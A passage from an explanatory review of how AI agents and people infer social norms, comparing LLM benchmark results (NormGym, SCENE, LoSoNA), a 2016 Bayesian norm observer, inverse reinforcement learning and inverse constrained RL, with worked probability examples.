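| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Humans, best result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Fifty people attempted 25 of the norms between them, and the human figure uses only the best performance on each. It therefore shows that people can solve the tasks, but it doesn't measure how well they usually do.

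In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) reviews methods of norm identification and notes that watching others is safer than trial and error, in which a newcomer has to break norms to discover them. The models in NormGym mostly learned by trial and error, and other agents' violations improved their beliefs less than their own did. In one trial, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It kept this belief while other agents made 173 unsanctioned moves that contradicted it, and revised it only when it received a penalty itself. Since NormGym punishes every violation, one of those moves was enough to refute the belief. Even the 2016 observer, which allows for missed violations, would have cut the odds of such a norm about fiftyfold after each move, from the absence of a sanction alone.

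The 2016 observer chooses from a given list of candidate norms, whereas a language model has to generate the right one. Even with a list of options, Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that Li and colleagues trained to pick the true norm, chose correctly only 47.0% of the time, up from 16.6% before training. The most successful training combined choosing permitted actions with judging other agents' actions, and raised joint success from 0% to 13.7%. The trained models still learned almost nothing from watching others.

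Like the older methods, the models also tend to infer too many norms. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% were additions that were neither part of the true norm nor implied by it. Li and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.6 Sol could tell norms from habits. They took eight norms that it had mastered and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit that never drew a sanction, such as pausing after every move. The model never mistook the habit for the norm itself, and it kept its perfect score on six of the eight. On one of the other two, it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way.

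Two studies of simulated group chats give somewhat better evidence of what models learn by watching. In *SCENE*, Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) placed models among chat members who followed a hidden norm. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to break the norm less often after their first breach if they had seen more demonstrations before it. Four open-weight models showed no such pattern. The correlations are modest, at −0.33 and −0.24, and may not show learning. If a norm is easy for a model to follow, the model will see more demonstrations before first breaking it and will also break it less often afterwards.

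Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026), in *LoSoNA*, removed sanctions and asked models for a single reply in each of 38 chats. Claude Fable 5, which Li and colleagues did not test, followed the hidden norm in 47.4% of them. The figure rose to 81.6% when the prompt mentioned that a norm might be relevant, so many of the model's failures came from not looking for a norm. That cannot explain the low scores in NormGym, where the prompts ask the model at every step what it believes the norm to be. A likelier reason for the difference is that models have already learned norms like those in the chats, such as giving short answers or not apologising, from their training data.

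## Inferring norms compared with inferring rewards

All these learners observe other agents' behaviour and explain it by a rule, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the same kind of observation and explains it by what the agent wants. Cranefield and colleagues do not discuss IRL in the 2016 paper, but other researchers have compared the two approaches, and their formulas differ in some further ways.

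### How inverse reinforcement learning works

IRL describes the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer adds a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or step. The agent then looks for a policy (a way of choosing actions) that maximises reward over time. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines IRL, by contrast, as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

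Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good. Ng and Russell therefore prefer rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead compute a probability for every candidate reward. They assume that the more valuable an action is, the more likely the agent is to choose it. If O is the record of an agent taking actions a₁ to aₖ in states s₁ to sₖ, the posterior probability of a reward function R is:

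p(R | O) = p(R) × [exp(α Q\*(s₁, a₁, R)) / Z₁] × … × [exp(α Q\*(sₖ, aₖ, R)) / Zₖ] / p(O)

Q\* is the value of an action, meaning the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The number α expresses how reliably the agent picks valuable actions. At zero, it chooses at random. Each Z makes the probabilities of the available actions sum to one. (Ramachandran and Amir merge the Z terms and p(O) into one constant, which ignores the fact that each Z depends on R.)

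The term p(O) is as hard to compute as p(D) in the norm model. Ramachandran and Amir avoid computing it by using a Markov chain Monte Carlo search, which needs only the ratio of two rewards' probabilities.

### What each method infers and assumes

| | 2016 norm model | Bayesian IRL |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer infers | A rule about paths | A reward for each state |
| What it knows beforehand | The agent's start, goal and possible plans | The states, the actions and their effects |
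| Whose rule or reward it is | The group's | Usually one agent's |
| Evidence | Paths and sanctions | The agent's own actions |
| How agents choose | Usually at random among compliant plans | More valuable actions more often |

The observer in the 2016 paper already knows an agent's goal and tries to infer which norms limit how the agent reaches it. In IRL, the goal is part of what the observer must infer. The results also have different uses. A newcomer that learns a group's norms can keep its own goals and avoid certain ways of reaching them, whereas an apprentice that adopts an inferred reward also takes on the other agent's goals.

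Standard IRL doesn't model sanctions. If a bystander scolds somebody for dropping litter, the scolding is the bystander's action, so it is evidence about what the bystander wants and doesn't change the estimate of the litterer's reward. Ramachandran and Amir mention that their method could use evidence from several experts, but that evidence would still be about rewards, not about what the experts demand of each other.

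Both methods rely on simple theories of choice. According to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), most IRL algorithms use one of three such theories, all of which treat people as roughly optimal with some random error. Real behaviour rarely fits any of them exactly. The 2016 model can represent preferences only through the weights on plans, which the observer must know in advance.

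### An agent that always avoids one route

In the four-node example, an agent travels from a to d through either b or c. Suppose it nearly always goes through c. Under the norm "never b", with 99% compliance, the probability of each trip through c is 0.995. Now suppose there is no norm and the agent dislikes b. With α set to 1, a difference in value of about 5.3 between the two routes also gives a probability of 0.995. Both explanations give every trip the same probability, so observing more trips would not help the observer choose between them.

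Observing a second agent helps distinguish a norm from private dislike if tastes differ. Suppose one person in five dislikes b this strongly, and the others don't mind it. A person is then about five times as likely to go through c on all ten trips under the norm as without it. Seeing two such people multiplies the odds of the norm over private dislike by about 25. But this works only if their tastes are independent. If the road through b is muddy, everybody will avoid it without any norm.

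A sanction can still distinguish between the explanations. Suppose somebody goes through b and a signal follows at once. The trip itself is equally unlikely under the norm and the dislike, so only the signal helps to tell them apart. With the 2016 settings, it favours the norm by 98 to 1. If nobody reacts, the lack of a signal favours dislike by about 50 to 1.

In the earlier calculation, the same sanctioned trip slightly lowered the odds of "never b". The alternative there was an agent with no preference between the routes, so the trip through b was strong evidence against the norm. A sanctioned trip is much stronger evidence for the norm when the alternative is a dislike of b, which also makes the trip unlikely.

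### How people separate norms from desires

In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) tested whether people reason this way by showing 200 American participants two illustrated stories. In one, a diner leaves a tray on the table, and an onlooker may ask the diner to return it. In the other, a pedestrian drops some paper, and an onlooker may ask the pedestrian to pick it up.

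Some participants estimated how common the norm and the relevant desires were, and how each would affect behaviour. Tan and Ong put these estimates into several Bayesian models. They then compared the models' conclusions with those of other participants, who judged how likely the norm and the desires were after seeing what the characters did. In the full model, a norm affects actions both directly and by changing what people want. The table gives the correlation between each model and the participants' judgments:

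| Model | Returning trays (obligation) | Not littering (prohibition) |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms and desires act separately | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms act only through desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Tan and Ong conclude that accurate inferences require both norms and desires. The littering story supports this, but in the tray story desires alone did as well as the full model. Tan and Ong suggest this may be because prohibitions conflict with what people want more often. Many participants were also certain of the norms before they saw anybody act, so the evidence could do little to change their minds. But the desire-only model contains no norm, so a newcomer could not use it to work out whether one exists.

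Participants' direct estimates are clearer. Even when Tan and Ong told participants what a character wanted, the participants expected more compliance and enforcement if the norm existed. They also thought a norm was less likely to exist after seeing someone break it, and more likely again if the onlooker objected. The observer in the 2016 paper also treats a sanction as evidence for a norm, offsetting the evidence against it from a visible violation.

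### Norms that depend on the past

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, argue that IRL cannot even represent some norms. Their argument has four steps:

1. Some norms depend on history. What an agent should do now may depend on something that happened earlier and has left no trace in the current state.
2. Standard IRL infers a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.
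3. An agent that maximises a Markov reward needs to look only at the current state to choose its best action.
4. Such an agent therefore acts in the same way in two situations that look alike now but have different histories. If the norm requires different actions, it will get one of them wrong.

In three of the six norm types in the 2016 paper (the two "eventually" types and the conditional "never"), whether a step is a violation depends on earlier steps. For example, a hospital may require anyone who has been in the garden to stay out of the operating theatre afterwards. If the state is just the room an agent is in, two visitors in the corridor outside the theatre are in the same state, even if only one has been in the garden and would break the norm by entering.

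Kasenberg and colleagues illustrate the argument with a care robot that must help a person only while it has consent. At each time step, the person has a 10% chance of giving consent and a 10% chance of withdrawing it. The robot has to act on the latest signal until the next one arrives. In each of 500 trials, an IRL algorithm learned from 30 correct demonstrations of 30 steps each and then controlled the robot. It did about as well as tossing a coin, choosing the wrong action in 30% to 70% of time steps in every trial.

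However, the robot can do this task without remembering the signals, because its state includes whether it gave care at the previous step. It can obey each signal when it arrives and otherwise repeat its last action. This policy depends only on the current state and follows the norm perfectly after the first signal. A Markov reward that gives a point for each action that fits the policy would produce the right behaviour.

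The algorithm could not find such a reward because it assigned values to the six states rather than to combinations of states and actions. The signals arrive at random whatever the robot does, so under any reward for states alone, the same action is best in every state. The robot should then either always give care or never give it. Each policy is wrong about half the time, which would explain the results. The experiment shows a limit of rewards that ignore actions. The general argument still holds for norms like the one about the garden.

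Designers can add the missing history to the state. If the hospital's state recorded whether a visitor had been in the garden, an ordinary reward could penalise entering the theatre afterwards. Kasenberg and colleagues accept this, but argue that designers would have to know in advance which part of the past matters, which is almost the same as knowing the norm. Recording the whole past is impractical, since the agent would never be in the same state twice. A learner could also extend the state as it goes along, but Kasenberg and colleagues point out that norm inference already does this. Their method turns each candidate norm into a small machine that records only the history relevant to that norm.

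The reply is convincing about the amount of memory needed. Each of the 2016 norms needs at most one yes-or-no record, such as whether the agent has been in the garden, whereas recording every visited node in the 35-node graph would mean distinguishing about 34 billion combinations. The reply is less convincing about foresight, because the designers of the 2016 model also decided beforehand which kinds of history a norm could refer to. Kasenberg and colleagues themselves suggest that a neural network with a memory might learn what to record, although the result would be harder to interpret.

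Kasenberg and colleagues also tested their norm learner on agents that followed no norms. In each of 50 trials, an agent moved around a 4 by 4 grid whose squares had random rewards. The learner looked for formulas that the agent's behaviour satisfied much better than random behaviour would, and then acted on them. In many cases it earned nearly as much reward as the agent it had watched. The researchers regard this as a strength, since describing an agent as if it followed a rule can help to predict its behaviour. But for a newcomer who wants to know what the group will punish, a norm inferred from a mere preference is a false positive.

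The two experiments do not compare the methods on the same task. Kasenberg and colleagues did not run their norm learner on the consent task and expected it to take a long time to find such a complex norm. Unlike the 2016 learner, theirs uses neither sanctions nor knowledge of the agent's goal, and it ranks formulas by their length and by how badly the agent violates them, without calculating odds.

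### Inferring constraints when the reward is known

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning lies between the two approaches. The observer knows the reward and infers the constraints, much as the 2016 observer knows the goal and infers the norm. Scobee and Sastry (2019) present an early version in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their model, paths with more reward are exponentially more likely, as Malik, Anwar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Forbidding a state removes every path through it and makes the remaining paths more probable. The algorithm starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the probability of the observed paths.

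For complete trips, this is the 2016 plan formula with full compliance and each plan weighted by the exponential of its reward. In the four-node example with equal rewards, forbidding b raises the probability of a trip through c from 0.5 to 1. The weights also account for one road being better than another, provided that the observer has the right reward. But full compliance is a strong assumption, since a single trip through b would permanently rule out the constraint, whereas the 2016 model allows for such violations.

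A learner that sees only good behaviour has no examples of what it should avoid. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, generate the missing examples by simulation. Their method learns from the demonstrations how actions change the state, then looks for nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward. If an expert passed up an easy gain, a constraint probably ruled it out. The observer needs no real violations, but anything missing from the assumed reward may look like a constraint.

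The learned constraint can also differ from the real one. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, give the example of a driver who must not hit a tree. The driver avoids both the tree and every combination of position and speed from which a crash would be inevitable. Safe demonstrations never enter this larger region, so a learner cannot tell from them which part of it is the tree. Qadri and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the method learns the whole region. In simulations, the learned region was larger for a car that turned and changed speed less easily. A more agile car that used the constraint learned from that car would be needlessly cautious.

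Norm learners face the same problem if a corridor leads only to a forbidden room. Compliant people avoid both, so their routes do not show which one the norm forbids. Prompt sanctions can show this, because a person who breaks the norm will be sanctioned only after entering the room.

In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) try to separate shared constraints from individual preferences. They simulated two kinds of traveller on a small grid, one that liked grass and one that liked rocks. Neither could enter water. From 20 unlabelled journeys, their method estimated both sets of preferences and searched for squares that, if forbidden, would make the two groups' journeys jointly more likely. It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but also some harmless squares that nobody had happened to visit. If the threshold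 was too low, it could also forbid squares that the travellers merely disliked.

Allowing for two kinds of traveller hardly improved the constraints. Over 50 runs, 86.9% of the squares the method marked as forbidden were actually forbidden, compared with 85.7% when it assumed all travellers had the same tastes. The standard deviations were above 15 percentage points. The water was a physical barrier rather than a norm. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not handle rules that people sometimes break, which would include most norms.

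### Ambiguous behaviour and bad examples

More data of the same kind may not resolve the ambiguity in either approach. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that several rewards are usually compatible with the same policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can identify the reward if the agent chooses with some randomness. Similarly, the norm observer could distinguish "never b" from "after a, next c" only by watching a trip that started at b.

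Even a correct inference about rewards may lead a learner to behave badly. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, describe a shopper who can buy or steal a trinket. It costs $30 and is worth $60 to the shopper, and being caught stealing carries a penalty equivalent to $100. Buying it brings a gain of $30, while stealing it brings an expected gain of $60 minus $100 times the chance of being caught. Stealing therefore brings the larger gain whenever that chance is below 30%, and an IRL learner that watches such shoppers will learn to steal.

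Norm learners can go wrong in the same way. If the regulars in a shop scold anyone who reports a thief, a newcomer will correctly infer a norm against reporting thieves and may obey it. Arnold and colleagues favour explicit rules partly because people can inspect and correct them. Somebody who reads "never report a thief" in the newcomer's list of norms can see that it is wrong and delete it, but the same attitude would be harder to find in a table of rewards.
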